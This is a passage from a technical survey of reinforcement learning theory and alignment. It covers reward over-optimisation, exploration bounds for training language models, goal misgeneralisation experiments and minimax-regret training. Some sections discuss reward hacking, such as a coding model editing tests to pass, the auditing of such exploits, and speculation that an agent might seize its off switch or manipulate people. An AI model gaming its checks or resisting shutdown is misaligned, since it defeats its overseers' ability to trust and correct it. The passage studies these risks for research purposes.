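Pessimism penalises good responses that happen to be rare. If the rare response in the two-response example were really worth 1, as predicted, the recommended χ² penalty would still limit its probability to 0.4%, and the policy would miss nearly all of the possible gain of 0.1. An agent that avoids unfamiliar situations likewise misses the good ones among them. The recommended β also depends on ε_r and C, which the developer doesn't know. Huang and colleagues could pick a good β because they had the correct answers.

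Neural networks don't come with reliable estimates of their own uncertainty, so developers can't just subtract an uncertainty penalty from each prediction. Chen and colleagues instead propose value-incentivised preference optimisation, which shapes the reward model during fitting by penalising it for predicting a large improvement over a fixed calibration policy. Suppose the labellers never compared the rare response with anything. A reward model that gives it 1 and another that gives it 0 fit the data equally well, and the method selects the second because it predicts a smaller improvement. The comparison with a fixed policy is necessary because preferences reveal only differences in reward. Adding 10 to the reward of every response to a prompt changes no predicted choice, but without the comparison it would make the reward model look more optimistic.

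Labelling new responses from the current policy corrects the errors in the learned reward that training has exploited. The bad response makes up about ten of every 10,000 samples from the reference policy, but about 9,570 after training with β = 0.01, so labellers will almost certainly notice it. New samples also provide a direct check on the second term of the regret bound. If 1,000 responses from the trained policy include no bad ones, the share of bad responses is below 0.3% with 95% confidence, whatever the coverage of the original data.

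But each round of labelling takes time and money, and the policy has to produce the bad responses before anyone can correct their rewards. Retraining on the corrected reward also creates a new policy, which may exploit another error. Suppose 100 rare responses have predicted rewards that are all different and all too high. A policy that fully optimises the reward produces only the highest-scoring one, so labellers may correct one per round and need 100 rounds to correct them all. More labels don't help if the labellers are wrong. If people judge the warehouse robot by the faulty scanner's count, new comparisons only reinforce the reward model's high score for going to the corner.

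The simplest remedy is to optimise less, by using a small n or a large β, or by stopping training early. This gives up real improvements as well as false ones. In the best-of-n example, the peak of 0.70 is well short of the 0.9 that a perfect reward model would allow. The right amount of optimisation also varies from prompt to prompt. If the flawed response were as common as the good one, every n above 1 would lower the average true reward. Huang and colleagues note that it may be impossible to know the critical n for a given prompt, so a developer who uses one setting for all prompts will over-optimise some and under-optimise others.

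## Reinforcement learning on language models: what the base model must already cover

For some tasks, a program can compute the reward, so developers don't need a reward model fitted to human judgements. The program compares a mathematical answer with the known one, or runs code against tests, and gives a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Such a check usually makes fewer errors than a learned reward, but a policy gradient method learns nothing from a problem until the model produces a response that passes. How often the base model passes therefore limits what training can achieve.

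### The whole response as one action

Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) note in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* that each token a language model writes leads deterministically to the next state. Since the agent has no transition probabilities to learn, theorists can treat the whole response as a single action, with the prompt as the context and the base model as the starting policy.

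Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) use this simpler form in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* and count two kinds of query separately. A reward query checks one response, which may require a human expert or a slow formal verifier. A sampling query draws one response from the model. The aim is to come within ε of the policy π⋆ that maximises expected reward minus a KL penalty of strength β. The coverage coefficient C, here the largest ratio between a response's probability under π⋆ and under the base model, is at most e^(R/β), where R is the largest possible reward.

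Suppose the base model produces a correct proof once in a million samples, and a correct proof earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0. With β = 0.05, π⋆ produces a correct proof 99.8% of the time, so C is about 10⁶. With β = 0.1, the stronger penalty limits C to about 22,000, but π⋆, the best policy under that penalty, produces a correct proof only 2% of the time.

### Why rare responses are expensive to find

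Foster and colleagues prove that an algorithm needs a number of samples of order

min{C, e^(R/β)}

unless it checks at least an eighth of all possible responses, which is hopeless for text of any length. The formal theorem is somewhat weaker than this summary. For R = 1 it has e^(1/(2β)) in place of e^(1/β), and it reaches that level only if the policy has at least about 1/β³ features. With β = 0.05, that means 8,000 features and a bound of about 22,000 samples, before an unspecified constant. The bound reaches a million only when β is below about 0.036.

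The theorem concerns policies π_θ of the form that a KL penalty produces when the reward is linear in d features of the response. Training adjusts the feature weights θ. The hard cases have one prompt and one hidden response that earns a high reward. The learner may sample from the policy for any θ, but the hidden response stays rare unless θ points almost exactly in the right direction. Finding that direction takes a number of tries that grows exponentially with d. The learner can instead sample from the base model until the response appears, which takes about C tries.

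In the proof example, a batch of 256 samples has about a 0.03% chance of containing a correct proof. Reaching a 50% chance would take about 690,000 samples.

### What active exploration saves

An algorithm that only checks responses sampled from its current policy needs many samples and many reward queries when good responses are rare. Online DPO (direct preference optimisation) works this way. It draws two responses, queries the reward for both, refits the policy and repeats. In the worst case, it needs on the order of C reward queries.

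A variant called XPO adds an exploration bonus and needs only about d²/ε² reward queries, however large C is. For ten features and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 queries instead of a million, ignoring constants and logarithms. This works because differences in reward are linear in the features, so checking one response also gives information about others, and a few well-chosen checks are enough to estimate all d weights.

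However, the learner can check a response and see its features only after generating it, so it can know which features a good proof would have and still be unable to produce one. XPO also requires solving an optimisation problem that nobody knows how to solve efficiently.

Foster and colleagues' own algorithm, SpannerSampling, keeps the number of checks low and has a running time polynomial in C. It works as follows:

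1. It draws many pairs of responses from the base model. If the difference between a pair's features points in a direction that earlier pairs don't cover, it checks both responses and keeps the pair. The number of pairs it keeps depends on the features, not on how many it draws.
2. It fits a reward function to all the checks so far.
3. It draws responses from the base model and accepts each with a probability that rises exponentially with its predicted reward. It ignores predictions in directions that the kept pairs don't cover.
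4. It checks the accepted response and one ordinary response from the base model, then returns to step 2.

With ten features, R = 1, β = ε = 0.05 and C = 10⁶, the formulas give about 40,000 reward queries and 6 × 10¹⁷ samples, again ignoring constants and logarithms. The sample count shows how loosely the algorithm "matches" the lower bound. The saving in reward queries is also uncertain at this scale. The hard cases need 8,000 features, for which the formula gives 26 billion reward queries. This is far more than C, so active exploration is guaranteed to help there only when good responses are much rarer.

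The policy that SpannerSampling returns still draws up to about C responses from the base model for each one it gives, ignoring logarithmic factors, so it doesn't turn the rare proof into a common output either. Foster and colleagues show that some search of this kind is hard to avoid. Under a standard conjecture about how long certain logic puzzles take to solve, no method that explores only by sampling from policies π_θ can be efficient in both checks and computation. This limit applies to XPO and every other method that changes only the training objective.

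### Rare responses made of ordinary steps

A correct proof can be very rare in a base model's output even if none of its steps is unusual. If a proof has 20 lemmas and the base model gets each one right half the time, it gets the whole proof right once in 2²⁰ attempts, or about a million. But a perfect policy is only twice as likely as the base model to get each lemma right.

Foster and colleagues give a second algorithm whose number of samples is polynomial in this step-by-step ratio instead of in C. It can return to any partial response and continue from there, and it learns the last step first, then works backwards. The theorem requires that the best policy adjust each step by a simple formula in known features. This condition can fail even when the reward itself is linear in the features. They call the result a proof of concept, and its number of samples depends much more heavily on the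 other quantities than SpannerSampling's does.

### Experiments with repeated sampling

The usual measure of what a model can already do is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k samples is correct. If training only makes the base model's existing solutions more frequent, the trained model should do much better at k = 1, and the base model should catch up as k grows. Yue and colleagues reported this pattern in 2025 (recounted in Qu, 2026, *Primitives and Paths*).

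Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, examined 29 school maths problems from the GSM8K benchmark that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model, got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. When they sampled the base model repeatedly, it solved 23.5% of the problems on average with one attempt at each, 78% with eight attempts and all of them with 64 attempts.

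These problems were never very hard for the base model. Du and colleagues counted a problem as unsolved if the model failed when it always chose its most likely next token, but with random sampling the model solved these problems about once in four attempts. The theory predicts that reinforcement learning will do well on them. The result doesn't show what happens to a problem that the base model solves once in a million attempts.

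In another model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, short training raised the share of responses with a correct answer in the required format from 5% to 17.5%, mostly by improving formatting. Du and colleagues reached 19.2% without training by adding a fixed set of directions to the base model's internal activations. But after another 2,000 training steps, accuracy regardless of format rose from 30% to 41%, which they regard as a modest but real gain in reasoning.

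A few token choices can account for much of the gain on harder problems too. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested Qwen3-4B-Base on 120 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. Training raised its single-attempt accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then let the base model write the answers but substituted the trained model's top token wherever the two models' top tokens differed, which was about 4% of positions. This hybrid scored 18.4%. Just making the base model start its answers with "Alright" raised its score to 13.2%.

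With 256 attempts per problem, the hybrid solved 67.5% of the problems and the trained model 61.4%. Training had made that model's responses less varied, which helps with a single attempt but wastes some of the later ones.

### Evidence that training widens what a model can do

In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) found a different pattern in agents that can search a small collection of documents. They trained one copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 200 questions, rewarding correct final answers, and for comparison trained another to imitate expert solutions to the same questions. The table gives the number of test questions, out of 100 of each kind, that each model solved at least once in 64 attempts.

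| Test questions | Base model | After reinforcement learning | Gained / lost | After imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths without search | 84 | 84 | 3 / 3 | 89 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 86 | 5 / 1 | 85 |
| Second search depends on the first | 77 | 81 | 5 / 1 | 73 |

On the last kind of question, the base model scored slightly higher with one attempt, at 36.3% against the trained agent's 33.5%. The trained agent overtook it at about four attempts and had its largest lead at 64, so the base model fell behind with more attempts instead of catching up.

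The evidence for this widening is weak. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 5 to 1 would happen 22% of the time. Adding the other search questions makes the split 10 to 2, and one at least that uneven would happen about 4% of the time. The test also cannot support Zhai and colleagues' claim that a question was beyond the base model "at any sampling budget", because a question that the model answers correctly 1% of the time has a 53% chance of going unsolved in 64 attempts.

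The advantage over imitation is clearer. On the dependent searches, the agent trained by reinforcement learning solved nine questions that the imitator didn't, while the imitator solved only one that the agent didn't. One likely reason is that the imitator varied its searches less. In 64 attempts at a question, it tried about 15 different sequences of searches on average, compared with 40 for the base model and 46 for the agent.

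Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, report a larger effect from adding a teacher. Their explanation of why ordinary training stalls starts from GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a common policy gradient method. For each problem, GRPO samples a group of responses and computes each one's advantage as

(its reward − the group's average reward) / (the standard deviation of rewards in the group).

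If one response in a group of eight is correct, its advantage is about 2.6, and each of the others has an advantage of about −0.4. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the reward contributes nothing to the model's update. For the one-in-a-million proof, all eight fail in all but about eight groups in a million.

Cai and colleagues therefore sample each training problem up to 256 times to find those the model can barely solve or can't solve at all. A teacher writes solutions to 20 of these problems. The model learns to imitate the solutions, then trains with GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty. The researchers repeat the whole process three times.

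On two years of AIME problems and a set of 500 easier competition problems, this curriculum raised average pass@256 across five models by 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. Of 538 problems that the base models had failed to solve in 256 attempts, the curriculum made 226 solvable. But 350 problems were still unsolved after training, so 38 of them must have been problems that the base models had solved.

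The size of this effect is less certain than its direction. A DeepSeek model that had already been trained to reason solved none of the 2024 AIME problems with one attempt and only 16.7% with 256. If a limit on response length or some other setting caused such low scores, the base model may already have been able to solve some of the newly solved problems. The paper's figures are also inconsistent for one model, whose benchmark scores imply 53 unsolved problems before training, while the reported count is 86. Ordinary training also sometimes expanded the range of problems a model could solve. It raised Qwen3-8B's pass@256 on the 2025 AIME from 12.2% to 36.7%, slightly above the curriculum's 33.3%.

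### Does training add abilities or bring them out?

Zhai and colleagues define a model's capability boundary as the set of problems it would solve with unlimited attempts. But a softmax policy gives every token some probability, so with unlimited attempts it would eventually write every possible response of the permitted length. Training therefore can never add a problem to this set. The useful measure is the number of samples a solution takes before and after training, and a study that stops at 64 or 256 samples can't distinguish a solution that takes a thousand from one that takes a billion.

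A large k can also make a model look more capable than it is. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 uniform random guesses have about a 23% chance of including the correct one. Qu therefore recommends checking the reasoning in a sample of the successful attempts.

Qu's way of reconciling the experiments is to measure, before training, how often the base model produces a complete solution and how reliably it performs each component skill on its own. If complete solutions already appear, training can make them more frequent, as with Du and colleagues' 29 problems. If the model has the skills but rarely combines them, training may teach it the combination, provided it sometimes succeeds. If the skills themselves are missing, the model needs other data first.

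In Qu's tests on three small models, some models reliably performed every component of a task but still failed to improve, because training never sampled a complete solution. A modest number of worked examples combining the components was enough for learning to start.

This is consistent with the lower bound, because practical training relaxes the conditions behind it. The hard cases use a single prompt, while real training covers many, and training on one problem can improve performance on others that share its steps. If training on easier problems raises the model's success rate on each of the 20 lemmas from 50% to 90%, it completes the hard proof about 12% of the time, without having searched through a million attempts at it.

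Treating the response as one action hides this possibility, because there are no separate steps to improve. An agent with tools also receives new information partway through and can use it to choose its next action. However, Zhai and colleagues' base model had the same search tool, so the tool alone doesn't explain the difference. They attribute the difference to training that favours strategies the base model already used, especially better ways of reasoning about what it found.

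A teacher removes the need to search, since one written solution to the hard problem replaces about a million samples. The theorem doesn't account for that solution because it comes from outside the model. Results depend on how developers use the teacher. Imitation alone made Zhai and colleagues' agent worse on dependent searches, but Cai and colleagues used a few solutions to make later reinforcement learning possible.

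### Sampling for behaviour that training may amplify

The same reasoning applies to unwanted behaviour. Suppose a coding model is rewarded for passing tests, and one way to pass is to edit the tests. Before training, developers can sample the base model on the training problems, run the checker and read what passes. Training can reinforce any exploit they find, starting with the first update.

GRPO's formula suggests that training favours cheating most strongly on problems that look too hard to teach the model anything, so these are the problems to check most carefully for exploits. If the model never solves a problem honestly, an exploit is the only response with a positive advantage. An exploit's advantage is close to zero when the model nearly always solves the problem honestly, because the other responses in its group get the same reward.

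Finding no exploit is weaker evidence than finding one. If 10,000 samples contain no exploit, its rate is below 0.03% with 95% confidence, but a training run that draws ten million responses could still include up to about 3,000 exploits. An audit should therefore draw about as many samples as the training run, which takes a lot of compute, or target its search. The effect of starting with "Alright" shows how much a model's default behaviour can understate what it does after a small change.

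Sampling is even less informative for long tasks. If an exploit requires 20 steps and the base model takes each step with 50% probability, an audit of 10,000 samples has about a 1% chance of including the complete exploit. Yet many of the steps, such as finding a file or changing its permissions, may also be useful in ordinary tasks. If training on those tasks raises the probability of each step to 90%, the exploit's rate rises from about one in a million to 12%, even though training never rewarded the exploit.

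Complete attempts from the base model give too few warnings about long tasks. Developers can reduce this problem by repeating the audit during training and by starting some samples partway through the task. With 15 of the 20 steps already complete, the base model finishes the exploit once in 32 attempts. But testing steps separately can give too many warnings, because training might never assemble the steps into an exploit. Qu's models could perform every component and still not learn the combination.

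## Low regret in training and the wrong goal in deployment

A bound on training regret covers only the environments in which the agent trains. Two policies that earn the same reward there have the same regret, even if one does what the developer wants everywhere and the other does so only in training. This can happen even if the reward is entirely correct. The second policy then scores badly on that reward outside training, whereas an agent that exploits an error in a learned reward scores highly on the learned reward.

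*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses the term "goal-environment ambiguity" when two goals lead to the same behaviour in training but not elsewhere. For example, an agent trained on labels that are always correct could learn to predict either the correct label or the label a human engineer would give. Both policies are optimal in training, but they differ wherever the engineer would be wrong.

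### The CoinRun experiment

In goal misgeneralisation, an agent keeps its capabilities in a new environment but behaves as if it were maximising a different reward. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of this failure in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

In the video game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 for reaching the coin. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent with PPO on levels with varied layouts, but always put the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall. They tested the agent on levels with the coin in a random reachable place. It still got past the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

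PPO also trains a value network, which estimates future reward. Across 950 images, this network gave much higher values near the end of a level than elsewhere, and whether a coin was present made no discernible difference. When Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, the agent ran through it in all 114 cases, although the estimated value was highest just before the wall. The policy had therefore learned to move right rather than to reach the coin, while the value network had learned to associate reward with reaching the wall.

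Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that varying the coin's position within the last 20% of the level was enough for the agent to reach coins anywhere. But in a maze where the agent had to find cheese near one corner, it kept relying on the location until the cheese could appear in quite a large region.

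It isn't always clear which goal is the wrong one. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to reach a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. The agent had no way to learn from its training whether colour or shape mattered.

They expect agents to learn substitutes that are easier to recognise than the intended goal or come up more often. Predicting which substitute an agent will learn is still a research problem. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies this by training agents to seek one object, or two objects in succession, then recording which object they choose when two are present.

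### When the difference is rare in training

Suppose that returns lie between 0 and 1, and that in 99.9% of training levels the best way to pursue the substitute goal is also the best way to pursue the intended one. An agent that always pursues the substitute goal in the best way has no regret on those levels and at most 1 on each of the others, so its average regret in training is at most 0.001. If deployment consists only of levels where the two goals require different behavior, its average regret there could be as high as 1.

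A no-regret guarantee eventually rules this agent out if it loses the full 0.001 on average, because its average regret then never falls to zero. But with the earlier regret bound of √(CK) and C = 10,000, the bound on average regret falls to 0.001 only after 10 billion episodes. If no training level separates the two goals, pursuing the substitute has zero regret, and no amount of training rules it out.

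A guarantee can carry over to deployment if the environment changes little. *Rationality Measurement and Theory for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Qian, Storkey and He, 2026) bounds how much worse an agent's choices can be in deployment than in training. Part of the bound is proportional to the Wasserstein distance between the two environments, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one into the other. The bound assumes that similar states have similar values. The part that depends on distance is small if the coin moves slightly, but the bound allows a large loss if the coin moves across the level.

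### Average reward and worst-case regret

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, ask whether a different training objective could prevent the failure. Let V(π; θ) be the expected return of policy π in level θ, and let

G(π; θ) = max over π′ of V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

be its regret there. Ordinary training aims for maximum expected value, which is the highest average of V(π; θ) over a fixed distribution of training levels. The alternative is minimax expected regret:

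min over π of (max over θ of G(π; θ)).

The minimax bounds discussed earlier concern what an algorithm loses while learning, whereas this objective compares finished policies by their worst level.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues call a level distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the substitute goal falls short of the optimum by more than C under the intended goal. They call a level non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the substitute goal is also optimal for the intended one. Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training and β their share in deployment, and assume all other levels are non-distinguishing.

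By their first theorem, if α is at most ε, at least one policy has an average return in training within ε of the best possible but pursues the substitute perfectly in deployment, where it falls short of the best return by more than βC. With α = ε = 0.001, β = 0.9 and C = 0.8, the shortfall is more than 0.72. The theorem shows only that such a policy exists, not that training will find it.

The second theorem guarantees that every policy within ε of the minimax expected regret is within ε of the best return under any distribution of levels. The policy can see which level it is in, so one policy can act optimally in all of them, and the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum therefore has regret of at most ε in every level. Always pursuing the substitute far exceeds this limit, because its worst-case regret can be as high as 1.

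The comparison is uneven because a regret of 0.001 is much harder to achieve in the worst level than on average. Ordinary training could also protect the rare levels that distinguish the substitute from the intended goal, if it were accurate enough. If these levels make up 0.1% of training, an average regret of one in a million across all levels keeps the average regret on the rare ones to at most 0.001. But if the number of episodes grows as 1/ε², reaching one in a million takes a million times as many episodes as reaching 0.001. Training on the levels with the highest regret could avoid many of these extra episodes. If half the training levels are distinguishing, always pursuing the substitute can produce an average regret of 0.5 instead of 0.001.

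### Experiments in mazes

*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020) introduced the method of training on high-regret levels. A program called the adversary searches for levels on which the current policy has the most regret, and the agent trains on them.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared this approach with ordinary training in three kinds of maze, varying the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10%. They trained all the agents with PPO, for 200 million steps in the first two mazes and 400 million in the third. The last column gives the approximate share at which ordinary training began to produce the intended behaviour.

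| Maze | Intended goal | Substitute goal | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top-left corner | 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | 1% |
| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys | 10% |

Below these shares, the agents still did well on ordinary levels and often reached the substitute goal on distinguishing levels, so they had not simply failed to learn the mazes.

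One adversary, PLR, stores 4,096 levels and keeps those with the highest estimated regret. It can find a distinguishing level only by drawing one at random. ACCEL, a more flexible adversary, also makes random changes to stored levels. In the first maze, every version of both methods produced the intended behaviour when 1% of levels were distinguishing, and some did so with fewer. ACCEL with exact regret calculations was robust in all three mazes at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels the researchers tried, down to one in 100,000.

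A program can solve each of these mazes, so the adversary can compute regret exactly. Without such a program, it has to estimate regret, for example by subtracting the agent's current average return in a level from the highest return the agent has ever earned there. If the agent has never reached the cheese in a level, both numbers are zero and so is the estimate, even though the true regret is large. In the keys-and-chests maze, where an agent seldom earns a high return by chance on distinguishing levels, ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than ordinary training.

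All the methods that used estimated regret failed when distinguishing levels became rare enough. In the main experiments, ACCEL's changes never turned an ordinary level into a distinguishing one, so it couldn't produce distinguishing levels unless it had already drawn one. When its changes could turn ordinary levels into distinguishing ones, ACCEL prevented misgeneralisation even if the original training distribution contained no distinguishing levels. Some agents that did well on average still failed when the cheese was in particular places.

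### What minimax regret training requires

The guarantee applies only if the possible training levels include those the agent will meet in deployment. The developer doesn't need to know the substitute goal in advance, but the adversary must be able to generate levels that expose it. A simulator may be able to move a coin, but it can't necessarily reproduce every situation a household robot will face. If no level that exposes the substitute goal is available before deployment, Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest other approaches, such as having the agent ask for help in unfamiliar situations.

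The regret must also be measured by the true reward. Suppose the faulty scanner is in 0.1% of the training warehouses. A robot that always moves parcels falls 8 short there under the scanner's reward, so its average shortfall is 0.008, and ordinary training might never teach it to go to the corner. An adversary that looks for regret under the scanner's reward would select these warehouses, and training in them would teach the robot to go to the corner. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that rewards may be wrong in such rare cases, and suggest future methods that treat the true goal as uncertain there.

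The guarantee also weakens if the agent cannot tell which level it is in. Suppose two levels look identical, but one rewards only going left and the other only going right. The best worst-case regret is 0.5, which the agent achieves by choosing at random. A policy that also has a regret of 0.5 on the cheese levels still counts as minimax optimal, although it could do better on them. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2024) points out that the agent can stop improving at this point, because the adversary keeps selecting levels where no further progress is possible. One remedy is to minimise the worst-case regret first and then reduce regret on the remaining levels.

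Using regret rather than reward matters because an adversary that looked for the levels with the lowest reward could keep choosing mazes in which walls surround the cheese. Every policy earns zero reward in such a maze and therefore has zero regret, so the agent would learn nothing from it.

### Why a simpler policy can win for a time

The first theorem shows that training could produce the wrong policy, but not when it would. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) proposes that this depends partly on how simple each policy is. The paper analyses an idealised learner that assigns a probability to every setting w of a policy network's parameters. After n episodes, the probability of each setting is proportional to its initial probability times e^(−n·G(w)), where G(w) is the setting's estimated regret.

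A policy that many parameter settings can produce has an advantage in this scheme. The paper's complexity measure, the local learning coefficient λ, describes how precisely the parameters have to be set. Near a given policy, the volume of settings whose regret is within ε of the policy's shrinks roughly as ε^λ. For example, with two parameters and a regret of w₁² + w₂², the settings with regret below ε form a disc of area πε, so λ is 1. If the regret is w₁² and the second parameter has no effect, the settings form a strip of width 2√ε, so λ is 1/2. When ε is 0.0001, the disc has an area of 0.0003 and a strip of length 1 has an area of 0.02. The second policy is simpler because fewer parameters need precise values.

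Leaving out smaller terms, the learner favours the policy with the lower value of

n · regret + λ · log n.

Because n grows faster than log n, the policy with lower regret is eventually favored, but a simpler one can be favored until then. The switch happens when n/log n equals the difference in λ divided by the difference in regret.

In the example where 0.1% of training levels are distinguishing, suppose the substitute loses the full 0.001 on average and the intended policy's λ is higher by 100. The learner then switches to the intended policy after about 1.4 million episodes. The switch is abrupt. After a million episodes the learner favours the substitute by a factor of about e³⁸², and after two million it favours the intended policy by about e⁵⁴⁹. If 10% of the levels are distinguishing, the switch comes after about 9,100 episodes. If none are, the difference in regret is zero, and more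 training only strengthens the preference for the simpler substitute.

### Stages in a simple maze

Elliott and colleagues tested these ideas on a simplified version of the cheese-in-the-corner maze with no internal walls. In the main experiment, the cheese was in a random place in 60% of episodes and in the top-left corner in the rest. They trained 25 networks with a plain policy gradient method. Training typically went through three stages, each with a higher average estimate of λ:

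- The agent moves up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese is (λ about 28).
- It heads for the top-left corner, passing through the cheese if that is on the way (λ about 126).
- It goes directly to the cheese (λ about 329).

Regret stayed roughly constant within each stage and fell sharply between stages, while the estimate of λ rose.

The rise in λ is the more informative result. Policy gradient methods can also stall for reasons unrelated to complexity, as in the earlier three-action example. Elliott and colleagues chose the settings for the 25 runs because they most often produced two transitions. With some other settings, the agent skipped the middle stage.

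The timing of the transitions gives mixed support to the theory. A lower discount factor penalises detours more, which increases the incentive to leave the first stage. The paper's fitted formula puts the transition from the first stage to the second at about 990 updates when γ is 0.98 and about 740 when γ is 0.97. Elliott and colleagues argue that putting the cheese in a random place more often also increases this incentive, but the formula puts the transition later in that case.

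The theorem requires that no episode earn more than the best expected return from its starting state. This holds in a deterministic maze, but a bet that pays 0 or 2 with equal probability violates it, because a winning episode earns 2 and the expected return is only 1. Elliott and colleagues revised this condition after Edmund Lau found an error in the original version. For policies that are only locally optimal, the theorem needs a further condition that doesn't follow from the first.

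### From the maze to alignment

Elliott and colleagues suggest that the same trade-off could favour a simpler misaligned policy over a more complex aligned one with lower regret. In their main example, stopping training early would have left an agent that didn't reliably seek the cheese. They also suggest that acquiring resources might be simpler to represent than a separate strategy for each of many environments, and so could be favoured even with higher regret. No experiment in the paper tests this.

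The argument relies on an analogy between the idealised learner and a network trained by gradient descent, and Elliott and colleagues describe the exact relationship between the two as an open problem. The theory also doesn't imply that the unwanted policy is always the simpler one. A developer would need to know the intended policy's λ to predict when training will switch to it, but the paper's method estimates λ from a network that has already learned the policy.

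## Whether theorems about optimal agents describe trained agents

Some alignment researchers think any capable agent must come close to satisfying the theorems on regret, so they want to state and prove safety in those terms. Others think theorems about maximising reward reveal little about what a network trained on reward ends up pursuing.

### Regret as a definition of learning

Vanessa Kosoy, who designed the delegating agent described earlier, holds the first view. She argues that any reasonable reinforcement learning algorithm must have Bayesian regret that vanishes in the limit, relative to some natural prior. Bayesian regret is regret averaged over environments, weighted by their probability under the prior. Kosoy thinks deep reinforcement learning satisfies such a bound too, but that theorists don't yet know the right prior or how fast the regret vanishes.

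Unless "natural" restricts the prior, the claim is empty, because any fixed policy is optimal in some environment. For example, an agent that always stays in A in the two-state world has zero regret relative to a prior that assigns probability 1 to B giving no reward. Until someone describes the prior for deep learning, we can't use the claim to predict what a particular network will do.

Kosoy argues for a mathematical theory in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023). A proof that a design is aligned would leave only the assumptions to check, as in cryptography, where a secure protocol still fails if someone uses their birthday as a password. She argues that experiments alone can't show how far a result extends to larger systems or new settings. A theory also supplies concepts, just as "heat" and "work" help engine designers even when they calculate nothing.

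Her starting point is AIXI, the idealised agent behind Golden Handcuffs, and much of the programme tries to repair its defects. These include traps, impossible amounts of computation, and the possibility that the true environment is not among the agent's hypotheses. A real agent can consider only environments simple enough to compute with, but the world contains other agents as complex as the agent itself. If Alice predicts Bob by simulating him while he simulates her, neither calculation ends. Kosoy and Alex Appel developed infra-Bayesianism to deal with this problem of missing hypotheses. A hypothesis in their theory is a set of probability distributions, so it can make predictions about some things and none about others. The agent plans for the worst distribution in the set.

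Another defect is that AIXI's goal depends only on what AIXI observes, whereas people care about things they never see, such as how many people have malaria. A theory without this restriction could express the warehouse robot's goal in terms of parcels rather than the scanner's count.

Even without traps, some natural-sounding guarantees are impossible. Suppose an agent must guess a 40-digit binary password and can always start again. The environment has a short description, but the agent needs about half a trillion attempts on average. This rules out a regret bound that grows only polynomially with the environment's description length and diameter.

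Kosoy published further papers on the theory in April and June 2025, and the second is on the program of the 2026 Conference on Learning Theory. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has taken up a related problem in its research agenda *Learning Theory*, which cites Kosoy's work and calls for guarantees for agents that can run on the hardware behind today's largest models. The agenda proposes looking for a prior that favours simple environments and still allows optimal planning in polynomial time. AISI says it knows of no earlier work on this question.

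### From a regret bound to a safety guarantee

A design Kosoy published in 2021 illustrates how a guarantee about performance could become one about safety. An AI assistant and its user share a keyboard, and at each step the assistant either acts or lets her act. She regularly reports her estimated chances of succeeding or failing within the next hour, day or month if she continues alone. From this the assistant learns to predict what she would do and how she would later judge the result.

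Suppose the user correctly estimates a 1% chance of an irreversible failure in the next hour. An assistant that searched every possible action for the best predicted result might find one that looks excellent but is certain to fail. Kosoy's assistant instead draws, say, five courses of action from its prediction of what the user would do, and takes the most promising. Each draw has a 1% chance of failure, so the chosen one fails at most 5% of the time, however badly the assistant judges the options. The assistant acts only when the expected improvement outweighs this extra risk.

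Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who wrote a long account of the programme, agrees that this system would be safe if its predictions were accurate enough and it could affect the world only through the keyboard. He doubts that anyone can prove the predictions are accurate enough when the system is better than people at difficult work. To predict whether a new idea in an essay will turn out well, the assistant must have the idea itself and work through its consequences. Byrnes thinks this takes a program that actively searches for useful concepts and receives reward for finding them. Such a program might discover that controlling its own off switch helps the search.

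Byrnes is therefore suspicious of the short argument that an agent with a regret bound won't seize its off switch because doing so would score badly and the bound rules out bad scores. The argument is valid if the bound holds for the actual program and the objective is correct, whatever goals the program has internally. But Byrnes objects that nobody will be able to prove the bound without dealing with those goals directly, which existing regret proofs don't do. He thinks a simple algorithm that reweights a list of hypotheses might avoid the problem but would be far less capable than a human.

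The disagreement is thus largely about which algorithms will become powerful. *Foom & Doom 2* attributes the competence of today's language models largely to imitation, which makes helpful and honest behaviour easy to obtain. It predicts that future AI behaviour will come from reinforcement learning and that the resulting systems will treat people as a resource to manipulate. If so, a safety argument that relies on the AI staying close to human behaviour, as the one for Kosoy's assistant does, would cover less of what these systems do.

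### Mistakes that a civilisation can make only once

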